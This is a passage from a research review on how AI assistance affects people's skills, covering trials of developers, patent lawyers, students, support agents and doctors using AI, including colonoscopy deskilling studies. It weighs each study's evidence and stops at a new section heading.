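| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The twelve people in the lower half of the table averaged about 69 percent, much the same as the developers without AI. The twelve in the upper half averaged about 33 percent. The entire loss seems to fall on those who delegated the coding or debugging. Asking AI for explanations seems to do no harm and to be nearly as fast as delegating.

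But the study did not assign developers to these patterns of AI use. Those who asked about concepts may have been the more able or curious half of their group. If so, they should be compared with the more able half of the developers without AI, who probably averaged 80 percent or more by a rough estimate. In that case, even the careful users learned less than they would have without AI. The fairest comparison could lie anywhere between that half and the whole group without AI. The four people who kept asking the AI to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have relied on it because they were already struggling. Only two people followed the highest-scoring pattern in the table. Anthropic says this part of the analysis does not establish causes.

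### Better work from the same skills

Newcomers can also use AI to produce work well above their own level without learning from it. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial in which 573 Boston Consulting Group consultants did data-science tasks outside their training. Those given ChatGPT and some training in how to use it scored higher than the others on three tasks, though lower than expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the others. Wiles and colleagues compare the AI to an exoskeleton, which strengthens its wearer only while it is on.

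There was no evidence that the consultants had learned, but that doesn't show they learned nothing. Those with ChatGPT did as well as their colleagues, whereas the developers with AI did worse than those without it. One reason may be that the data-science problems were beyond the consultants, who would have learned little from them even without ChatGPT. Newcomers to other jobs may keep more of what they gain. Yao, for instance, mentions customer-support agents who still worked faster during outages of their AI assistant than they had before they got it.

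### Patent lawyers over three months

The longest test of AI on the job is the trial of patent lawyers discussed earlier, which Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) published in September as a working paper, *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* A patent's claims are the sentences that define what it protects, and one careless word in them can be expensive. Lawyers call words such as "must" and "essential" patent profanity because they needlessly narrow the protection. Learning to write and check claims takes years of practice under senior colleagues.

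Park's (2026) Korean-language summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, gives the fullest account of the design. Google invited 24 law firms that regularly do patent work for it, and 11 joined. Of the 133 lawyers, 90 chosen at random received InFlow, an unreleased Google writing tool that could revise passages, insert new text and criticise a draft. The other 43 used their usual legal software. After about ten days, and again after about ninety, the lawyers wrote part of a patent from an inventor's notes. Two lawyers from an outside firm graded all the work.

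With AI, the lawyers' drafts were better by just over a third of a standard deviation both times, and juniors (less than seven years' experience) gained more than seniors. At day 90 the lawyers also did a task for which nobody had AI. They marked corrections on a patent draft full of errors and listed its strengths and weaknesses. Firms need lawyers who can review a draft whatever tools they buy because, as Nordqvist notes, the US Patent and Trademark Office holds the people who file an application responsible for its accuracy.

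On that review, seniors who had worked with AI for three months scored about 0.45 SD above seniors who had not. Juniors who had worked with AI scored no better on average than other juniors, but had more strong results and more weak ones, according to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* In *The economist behind the 'China shock' says AI is a paradoxical 'skill-disequalizer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), David Autor, the MIT economist who led the trial, called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". Juniors' drafts moved closer to seniors' while they were using AI, but the gap between what the two groups could do without it grew.

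As far as anyone can tell, the juniors did not get worse. The lawyers took the review test only once, at the end, so the results can be used to compare the groups but not to measure how much anyone changed over the three months. Juniors with and without the tool may have improved equally.

### Why seven years might matter

Autor's explanation is that only lawyers who already had "foundational mental models" could build on what the AI gave them. Suppose the AI drafts a claim stating that a drone must carry a camera. A senior lawyer already has a rough idea of the claim, so she notices that the requirement doesn't belong and removes it. The next day the AI finds a broader wording than the one she had in mind, and she remembers it. A junior who has no version of her own to compare with the draft reads a fluent sentence and moves on. This fits Bjork and Bjork's point that a difficulty helps only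 learners with enough background to handle it. It may also explain the split among juniors, if only some had enough background to make such comparisons.

Another possible explanation is the test itself. Autor and colleagues describe reviewing a flawed draft as close to what senior lawyers normally do without AI. A senior who spends three months checking an AI's drafts gets extra practice at this. Juniors mainly write drafts, and the trial didn't test whether anyone could still write a good one alone, because the AI group had the tool for both drafting tasks. Juniors and seniors could have gained or lost drafting skill, and the trial would not have shown it. The document that everyone reviewed was also AI-generated, and lawyers who had read such text every day may have known its usual faults.

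The developers learned less about Trio when they had AI, even though more than half of them had at least seven years of experience. Perhaps experience helps only when the AI is working on something the person already knows well. A veteran Python programmer who is new to Trio can judge ordinary Python code, but she can tell no better than a beginner whether Trio code handles an error properly. If that is right, a senior lawyer who moves into a new branch of law could be in the same position as a junior when using AI. No trial has tested this directly.

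### How much weight the lawyers can bear

Only 24 juniors took the review test, and 7 of them had worked without AI. Rough arithmetic puts the plausible range for the juniors' average at about 0.9 SD in either direction, so they may have gained or lost as much as the seniors gained. The wider spread in their scores comes from the 17 who used AI. The seniors' result, from 45 lawyers with AI and 22 without, is less uncertain but still imprecise. The trial therefore gives fair evidence that seniors learned something, but leaves open whether juniors really differed from them. Autor's registration had allowed for up to 350 lawyers, which would have made the estimates more precise.

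About a third of each group dropped out, 14 of the 43 lawyers without AI and 28 of the 90 with it. Because the rates were similar, it is less likely that one group lost its weakest members and the other did not. Those who stayed may still differ from those who left. If overworked juniors were the most likely to drop out, for example, the results leave out the people most tempted to let the tool do everything. The graders also agreed only moderately with each other (the correlation between two graders' scores ran from 0.47 to 0.59), which makes real differences harder to detect.

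Google employed six of the seven researchers. It also conducted the study and paid its direct costs, Lichtenberg reports. Google's representatives described the paper as independent research that Autor did during a fellowship there. Google's interest would be a reason to doubt the favorable results (the better drafts and the seniors' gain), but not the juniors' lack of gain, since a company promoting a tool would prefer to report that it trains people.

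### Law students who started with AI

In a trial at the University of Minnesota, law students who had used AI to synthesise legal materials did better than those who had not when they later had to apply the rules without it. Bednar and colleagues, who published the trial in April 2026, had suspected that the students who used AI would struggle at that stage. The result also conflicts with Autor's explanation, which implies that students should learn little from an AI because they have less experience than any junior lawyer. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the researchers, discusses the trial in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*.

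Most trials of this kind end with a fresh problem, but in the Minnesota trial the later task used the same rules that students had worked out in the earlier one. Students who did the earlier task without AI had only their own reading of the materials, and a student who misreads a rule will misapply it however well she reasons. The AI users' better scores may therefore reflect a better understanding of the rules from the earlier task more than better reasoning.

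This result is still useful because much legal work involves reading material and then applying it, and a junior who understands the rules sooner is better off. But it does not show whether these students could make sense of the next set of materials without help, which is the skill a law firm hopes a new associate will develop. The patent trial was a harder and more informative test because its final document was new to everyone.

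The students may also have been unusually good at using a chatbot. Schwarcz points out that legal training teaches people to ask follow-up questions, try out hypothetical cases and challenge an answer. The better-scoring developers used their chatbots in a similar way. However, Midwest Frontier AI, a consultancy that trains lawyers, reports that AI improved the weakest students' work and may have made the strongest students' work worse, without changing how they ranked. It adds that the material was new to the students, and that the researchers advise lawyers to use AI mostly where they know enough to check it. The patent lawyers' results are consistent with that advice.

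### Three days of teaching oneself

Many newcomers learn a subject largely on their own, from whatever they can find. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, used 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, as stand-ins for people in their first job. The students had to spend at least three hours a day for three days studying how large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) work. One randomly chosen group could use any source except a chatbot, including textbooks, videos and classmates, while the other could use only the free version of ChatGPT. Students who scored in the top tenth on the exam earned an extra $150.

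The ChatGPT students averaged 56 percent on the exam and the others 48 percent, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Unlike participants in the Trio experiment, these students studied for a fixed minimum time and had a reason to learn, and AI helped them. AI also helped in Vermont under similar conditions.

Three features of the experiment make the gain hard to interpret. Every student could bring a page of notes to the exam, and a student with ChatGPT could presumably have had it write the page, so the exam did not fully test unassisted skill. The subject also favoured the ChatGPT students, who spent at least nine hours using the kind of system they were studying. Finally, 20 students in the group without a chatbot dropped out, compared with 9 of the others. Anand and Idan take this as a sign that people lose motivation when they cannot use AI. That is plausible, but the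 uneven dropout makes the two groups of finishers less comparable, and the true benefit of ChatGPT could be larger or smaller than 8 points.

Students' skill with AI predicted who gained most from ChatGPT, while their grades and prior knowledge did not. Anand and Idan call this skill AI interaction competence, meaning the ability to write precise prompts, check the output and refine it. Beginners with this skill gained a great deal, much more than those without it. The finding would be important if the measure were clear, but the paper says in one place that students rated this skill in an opening survey and in another that they did not rate it at all.

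Beginners also seemed to need some knowledge of the subject before ChatGPT helped them much. In an exploratory analysis, students who knew very little at the start gained no obvious advantage from it over those using ordinary materials. Among beginners using ChatGPT, those given a short list of topics in the order to study them scored 45 percent, compared with 38 percent for those without one, though the difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beginners told to study an extra hour a day scored 37 percent, no better than the rest. Most likely, they did not know what to ask, and the extra time did not help with that. The junior lawyers who gained nothing from their AI may have had the same problem.

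### Programmers who must eventually compete without AI

These trials are all short compared with the years it takes to become good at a job. Yao's study covers eight years, from 2018 to 2025, but without random assignment. It follows 10,419 people on Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and enter contests. Nobody enforces limits on AI there. Some of these users also reached international programming competitions, which ban AI in their finals and qualifying rounds.

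The records do not show who used AI, so Yao looks for signs of it. Someone who pastes a problem into a chatbot tends to solve it on the first attempt, make fewer attempts overall, and seldom submit several quick corrections in a row. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary Codeforces users whose practice fit this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain in that period. Among users who had reached the international competitions, the link was weaker and could have been chance. For people who began competing in the AI era, a shift towards the pattern before the university competition was associated with higher team scores there.

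Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filter out programmers who let AI replace their practice, while those who qualify used it to practise better. This is a sensible idea, but the pattern is an ambiguous sign of AI use, because a programmer who simply improves will also solve more problems on the first try and then do well in competition. Yao's main defence is that the link between the two was weaker among competitors who started before AI coding tools existed, whereas improvement alone would have produced it in them too. However, the shift in practice did not closely match the timing of the release of either GitHub Copilot (an AI coding assistant) or ChatGPT, which makes it harder to attribute to AI.

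The link with slower progress is easier to believe, since improving programmers would push the figure the other way. But it is small, and waning interest in the hobby could still explain it. The small average may hide a larger loss among those who delegated nearly everything, as the junior lawyers' split scores suggest. Codeforces users choose how hard to practise, and few have a manager waiting for the result. Employees under a deadline have more reason to delegate, and a hobby's records cannot show how many would.

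## Do experienced professionals lose skills they already have?

The junior lawyers and the developers new to Trio mostly missed a chance to learn. Experienced staff could lose skills they already have, but very few researchers have compared their unaided work before and after they start using AI. Loss is not inevitable. In the longest trial of generative AI at work, senior patent lawyers who had used it for three months were better at reviewing a draft without it. The evidence that experts do get worse comes mainly from medical studies of AI that reads images.

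### How fast unused skills fade

A 1998 meta-analysis of skill decay by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that people had lost about 0.1 SD within a day of training and about 1.4 SD after more than a year without using the skill. Skills faded more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demand accuracy than on those that demand speed. This pattern fits the airline pilots who could still fly by hand but lost track of where they were.

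Later research, much of it in medicine, finds that skills decline at different rates. According to *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia*, a systematic review, skill at emergency airway management and defibrillation drops four to six months after training. Skill at keyhole surgery drops after six to eight months, and at inserting a dialysis catheter only after a year. In *Surgery and technical skill decay*, the shortest interval before a decline is 11 weeks, for medical students who had learned the harder keyhole techniques, such as tying knots inside the body.

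People often keep much of what they learned. *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* reports that after a year, beginners had kept about 76 percent of their gain in speed, 68 percent of their reduction in errors and 60 percent of their improvement in rated quality. Speed lasted best, as in Arthur's review, but the plausible ranges overlap, so the order could be due to chance.

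Regular practice prevents much of the skill loss. In a randomised comparison, *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills*, people who stopped practising took 309 seconds to complete a suturing task after six months, up from 196. Those who kept practising at home improved from 218 seconds to 189. Resuscitation skills fade quickly after a single course but last longer with repeated training, according to *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education*.

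This research is a poor guide to experts who use AI. Most participants had recently learned a skill and then stopped using it. Experts have practised for decades, which should slow the loss, and they seldom stop completely. They keep doing the work with AI's help, and nobody knows how much practice that gives them.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

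In late 2021, four Polish colonoscopy centres installed an AI that marks suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. Unlike generative AI, this image-detection tool takes over some of the looking but doesn't write or offer reasoning. The centres were taking part in a trial of such tools, so the system came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used the days without AI to check whether doctors worked as well unaided as they had before it was installed.

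The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. Nineteen doctors performed the colonoscopies in the comparison. Each had done more than 2,000 before, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

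| Period | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69). If the patients were otherwise alike, then in about 6 of every 100 people the doctors were missing growths they would previously have caught.

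Any growths they missed were probably small. The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods, at 0.062 and 0.063 per examination. They found six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards.

### Other explanations for the fall

Other things besides the use of AI changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. But these figures leave out screening examinations, which the suspension had stopped,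 so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to settle this.

Patients in the second period were also slightly younger (a median of 59 against 62), and more of them were men (45 percent against 38). Budzyń and colleagues point out that men have more adenomas, so the larger share of men should have raised the detection rate. They say less about age, which matters more and should have lowered the rate, since doctors had 3.6 times the odds of finding an adenoma in patients aged 60 or over. Their adjustment only divided patients into those under 60 and those 60 or over. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a review by a Stanford gastroenterologist, concludes that the adjustment probably did not fully account for the differences between the patients. *Augmentation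 or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) adds season as another difference, since the study compared autumn with winter.

If the later patients simply had fewer growths, we would expect fewer advanced adenomas and cancers too, but neither fell. This somewhat supports the explanation that the doctors missed growths, though the numbers are small.

Zhou also asks how patients were assigned to days without AI, because the paper does not make clear that assignment was random for all of them. Staff who knew the schedule could have booked higher-risk patients on days with AI, which would lower the unaided rate without any loss of skill. But this could not change the overall rate, which was 24 percent across all 1,382 later examinations, with and without AI, still more than 4 points below the earlier rate.

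Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good few months. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7 percent, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent for the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent for the 14 male doctors, and the men's smaller drop could easily be chance. There is no obvious reason why the AI would have harmed women's skill so much more. A simpler explanation is that a few doctors started from an exceptionally high rate, though Budzyń and colleagues had too few examinations per doctor to check this.

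In a December 2025 reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori wrote that they had designed the study "to generate hypotheses rather than to provide definitive conclusions", and called for trials that control for changes over time. They also defended the idea that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Doctors in these trials find more adenomas with AI than without it, but they may have become worse at working without it through using it on other days. The Polish figures are consistent with this idea, since the detection rate with AI was 25.3 percent, higher than the 22.4 percent without it but lower than the 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. They are equally consistent with later patients having had fewer small growths to find.

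### A lost skill or a lapse of attention?

Even if the AI caused the fall, disuse is an unlikely reason, because the doctors did nearly half of their later diagnostic examinations without AI. Osmani doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also think that doctors came to rely on the tool and grew less focused without it. They cite a laboratory study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was marking it. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the mark may keep waiting even when the AI is off. That habit would harm patients as much as a lost skill would, but it should be much easier to correct.

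van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in one of the letters, describe the change as "skill reallocation". On their account, doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths practise spotting less and put more attention into other parts of the examination, such as making sure the camera has seen the whole lining of the bowel. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals keep up the skills that doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. It's a reasonable way for a profession to adapt, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. If their attention had moved somewhere more useful, one might expect them to find more with the AI on than they used to find alone, and they did not.

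### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Three of the six ended with a higher rate than they started with, and three with a lower one. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 percent to 39.5 percent with AI, then returned to about its original level once AI was removed, after adjustment for differences between patients. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

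For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely, although a smaller one is possible. Two features of the study weaken the comparison. The 5-millimetre threshold excludes the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The AI also had not helped the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to depend on it.

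Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the harm may be temporary. A three-year Japanese study is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors there worked both with and without AI, as in Poland, but their detection rate in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had found the most adenomas before AI kept up their high rate, whereas in Poland detection rates fell most at the best centres.

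Over three years, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience, which may have hidden some loss of skill. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese researchers suggest instead that doctors may have learned from the AI and kept the improvement when working without it. They add that the studies differ too much in length, patients and method to settle the question. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also calls the evidence inconsistent.

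Based on the three studies, a detection tool is unlikely to do lasting damage to an experienced doctor's detection skills. It is still unclear whether the tool makes doctors less watchful on the days they work without it. A trial could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to work entirely without AI, rather than only randomizing the days on which doctors use it.

Some surgeons think the worry about deskilling is premature. Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) argue in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* that it becomes legitimate only when a machine does a medical task entirely by itself. Until then, they say, clinicians have to confirm or override each suggestion, and they learn by doing so. But the accountants in Northern Europe were also required to check their program's reports, and they stopped reading them. Oettl and colleagues' examples of improvement are mostly of assisted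 performance, such as trainee radiologists who scored chest X-rays more consistently while using a tool.

### "Intuition rust" among cancer specialists

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, studied an AI system that a North American hospital group had bought to draft radiation treatment plans. These plans set out how to give a tumour a high dose while sparing the organs around it. Clinicians review and adjust the drafts. The system, which the paper calls RadPlan, made planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better.

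In the study's first 12 months, the researchers worked with 42 people: 15 radiation oncologists, 12 medical physicists, 7 dosimetrists (who construct the treatment plans) and 8 administrators. They held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which they watched people work and asked them to think aloud. A few months in, an oncologist with 16 years' experience told them, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something in a complex plan was off, but now did so less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this gradual dulling of expert judgement "intuition rust".

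Some of the evidence goes beyond the dosimetrists' own impressions. A dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's. By the ninth month, at least three of the seven dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. At one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch. They succeeded but took longer than they used to.

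That exercise is the study's only test of unassisted skill. It was informal, and there was no recorded earlier time to compare against. The dosimetrists' other remarks are ambiguous. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan, but faster planning had let the hospital treat more patients, so she might have struggled even if she had kept her old skills. The paper's list of participants shows 24 people who were each interviewed once, so the interviews did not follow anyone through the year.

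The setting may also have encouraged pessimistic answers. Before the study began, many of the clinicians already expected AI to sideline or replace them, and they heard one another's worries at the workshops. The researchers also changed the system partway through, adding a display of who had decided what and why, so the findings from later months are about a slightly different tool. Plan quality stayed within acceptable bounds throughout.

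The oncologist may still be right about himself. Experts may notice a change in their judgement before any error shows it, and hospitals want the person checking the AI to sense when something is wrong with a plan. The study gives good reason to test such people, ideally by mixing flawed plans in with sound ones. So far it is evidence that some specialists feel their skills fading and have changed how they work.

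### Radiologists, developers and accountants

Radiologists have used AI that reads images for years, so they are an obvious group to test. Sánchez searched four medical databases in summer 2026 for evidence that AI had weakened doctors' unassisted performance in any specialty, and found it only in the Polish study. (One person chose the studies, and neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese one is among the nine that the review appraises.)

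The experiments on radiologists that Sánchez describes measure automation bias. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among beginners and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced, so experience gave only partial protection. In another, ten breast-screening readers caught 71 percent of a set of cancers when working alone, but only 39 percent when they used an AI that had missed those cancers. In both experiments, the readers made these mistakes while they had help from an AI, or believed they did, so the results are not evidence of lost skill.

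Direct evidence on whether experienced software developers lose skills is missing. No published study appears to have tested experienced developers without AI, given some of them AI for several months, and then retested them all without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) presents Shen and Tamkin's trial as a sign that AI degrades engineers' abilities, but that trial tested how well developers learned something new, not whether they had become worse at programming they already knew. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, is studying how AI changes the way developers learn and retain coding skills.

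The Northern European accounting firm is the best example of experienced staff losing a skill by relying on software, but that software was not AI, and there seems to be no comparable study of accountants who use generative AI.

### What surveys of worried professionals can show

Scientific American reported that in a survey of US health-care workers published in June 2026, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses said they worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The article says their fear "might be justified" and describes the Polish study. But the survey measured only how many people were worried, so it adds nothing to that study's evidence. Many of them may have been worried because they had read about the Polish doctors, whose results had made news the previous summer.

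People can also lose a skill without noticing, as the accountants did, so how worried a profession is may not show whether it is losing skills. Worry could even protect a skill if it prompts doctors to do some cases without AI. Surveys of employers have a further weakness, because managers who report skill loss have usually seen only the work their staff did with AI. They will find it hard to tell whether someone can no longer write a report alone or no longer bothers to.

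Surveys are still useful for deciding where to look for skill loss. When most physicians say they fear losing skills, hospitals have a reason to measure what their doctors can do without AI. This is fairly easy for colonoscopy because many clinics already record detection rates, but few other professions keep a comparable measure.

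## What do people gain by handing mental work to AI?

Researchers have measured the benefits of handing mental work to AI more often than they have measured lost skill. Most of this evidence concerns how fast and how well people work while they have the AI. A few studies also test whether any improvement lasts, and a few others examine what people do with the time they save.

### The case for offloading

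The most obvious gain is time. If AI drafts the retail analyst's monthly report in a minute, she gets back most of a day, which she could spend visiting the northern shops whose falling sales she has been explaining from a spreadsheet. This can be the right choice even if she writes better reports than the AI, because writing them takes time she could spend in the shops. Economists call this comparative advantage. People gain most by concentrating on what they do best relative to the alternative and leaving the rest to someone or something else.

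Handing work to AI may also let people specialise over a career. Nobody can keep up every skill, and people improve at what they practise, so an analyst who hands drafting to AI may become much better at finding causes. On this view, losing some skill is a normal part of gaining another, and researchers who test only the skill people handed over will miss any skills they gained.

AI may also help people who do a task badly. A clerk who struggles to write a formal letter has little letter-writing skill to lose. With AI he can send letters as good as his colleagues', and perhaps get a job that his poor schooling would otherwise have ruled out.

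The most ambitious claim is that AI can teach people while they work. A new employee usually learns from a busy supervisor who sees only a fraction of her work, whereas an AI can suggest improvements on every task while she is doing it. If that works, she saves time and becomes more skilled.

These arguments need different evidence. Faster reports support the argument about time only if the analyst does something useful with the day she saves, and better reports don't show that she has learned anything.

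Early experiments mostly tested speed and quality. In 2023 Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published an online experiment in which 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks with or without ChatGPT. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that in that experiment ChatGPT improved writing quality by about 0.45 standard deviations and reduced the time taken by about 0.83, and that weaker performers gained most. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the many similar studies that followed, puts the productivity gains at 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller in studies of changes that happened outside an experiment.

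More than 70 percent of the experiments in that review used simple, well-defined tasks, which probably makes the AI look more useful than it is. According to the review, the gains of weaker participants may come from "passive pasting", in which people hand in the AI's output unchanged. Good pasted work still benefits an employer, but the person who pasted it may be no more capable than before.

### Support agents and the outage test

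The best-known evidence from a real workplace comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' technical questions by chat for a large software company. Most worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes. The company gave many of them an assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The assistant's developers had trained it further on past chats, giving extra weight to those of the top agents. It suggested replies that the agents could send, edit or ignore.

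Customer-support agents got the AI assistant at different times, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare those who had it with those who did not. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour, up from about 2 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not.

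Managers chose who got the assistant and when, so this was not a randomised trial. The company had randomly assigned access in a pilot with about 50 agents, and the results were similar. But the researchers had no record of who was in the pilot's control group, so they compared its users with everyone else.

The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned anything or only relied on the tool. The assistant sometimes crashed, for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, and its developers recorded the worst failures. During those outages, agents' chats were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before they had the assistant. If the agents had come to depend on it, their chats without it should have been at least as long as before.

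The gain also grew with exposure. Agents who lost the assistant after one month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who lost it after three months were clearly faster. This is the most persuasive part of the test, because if customers had simply asked easier questions during outages, recent users should have sped up as much as established ones. Only agents who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the start kept a gain, while those who mostly ignored them were no faster during outages, even after months with the tool. That fits the idea that agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers reacted, although those who chose to follow them may have been keener learners anyway.

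The test has several weak points:

- Outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. Taken literally, they imply that agents were faster with the assistant down (15 to 25 percent) than with it working (10 to 15 percent). Chance or a different mix of questions is a likelier explanation.
- The researchers knew how long each chat lasted but not whether the agent had solved the problem. An agent who gave up early would look like one who had improved.
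- An outage could miss some agents, such as those who had logged in before the crash. Some chats in the outage periods may therefore have had the assistant after all.

Even if the agents did learn, they had unusually good conditions for it. The assistant normally offered nothing in 30 to 40 percent of chats, and agents adopted only 38 percent of its suggestions on average. They must have written many of their replies themselves, so they kept practising, like the chess players who bought computers. An analyst who sends on a report written by AI gets much less practice. The assistant also had more to teach the agents because their managers gave them little guidance. Managers met each agent once a week and often pointed to a poor number without explaining how to improve it.

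The best agents' resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly with the assistant, yet they adopted more and more of its suggestions over the following months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the agents may have accepted adequate suggestions to save the effort of finding better answers. The decline occurred while they were using AI, and the outage test did not measure whether these agents in particular had become worse without it.

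### Faster service at Alibaba

A large randomised experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba gives firmer evidence about speed and quality. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, describe how the company gave randomly chosen chat agents on Taobao, its shopping site, an AI assistant that diagnosed a customer's problem and proposed a solution. The agents handled returns, refunds and similar requests, often several at once.

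Agents with the assistant identified problems sooner and finished chats faster, and customers gave them higher ratings. But customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem within three days, so the assistant didn't noticeably improve the solutions. The assistant still helped, because agents spent less time on each problem and customers got the same result sooner. But a manager who looked only at ratings would overestimate its effect.

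The effect again differed between agents, with lower-rated agents improving most while the top fifth got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. The decline is unlikely to be luck, because the researchers could compare the top agents with equally well-rated agents who had no assistant. They seem to have lost track of their conversations. When they used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly later in the conversation, and more customers contacted the company again within ten minutes. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted a routine that had worked well. The decline looks more like trouble managing several chats at once than fading skill.

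### Help for people with less education

Both groups of agents had already passed a company's hiring process, which narrows the differences between them. Cruces and colleagues tested whether AI helps people with less schooling catch up. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina, aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and at most part of a degree, and the others had completed more than half of one. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on GPT-4.1.

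Without AI, the more educated people did better by 0.548 SD. AI raised their scores by 0.834 SD and those of the less educated by 1.242 SD, which cut the gap to 0.139 SD. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered further questions without AI, including one about the root cause of the business problem. Among the less educated, those who had used AI did better on these questions by 0.171 SD than those who had not. For the more educated, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit therefore disappeared once people stopped using AI, but neither group ended up worse off.

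The follow-up questions came only minutes later and were about the same case. Like the Minnesota law students, participants with AI may have understood that case better without being better at solving the next one. Cruces and colleagues do not treat the follow-up as a general test of skill formation. They also found that people who relied heavily on the assistant did well on the main task whether or not they worked hard, but did much better on the follow-up only if they had also worked hard. Participants chose how hard to work, so this pattern is a correlation.

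AI does not always help weaker workers more. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI business adviser had no significant average effect on Kenyan entrepreneurs' revenue or profit, though stronger businesses gained and weaker ones lost. They also cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which mainly the experienced ones gained. One plausible reason is that support chats and short writing tasks have a clear goal, whereas a struggling business owner has to judge which advice is worth following.

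### Developers who thought they were faster

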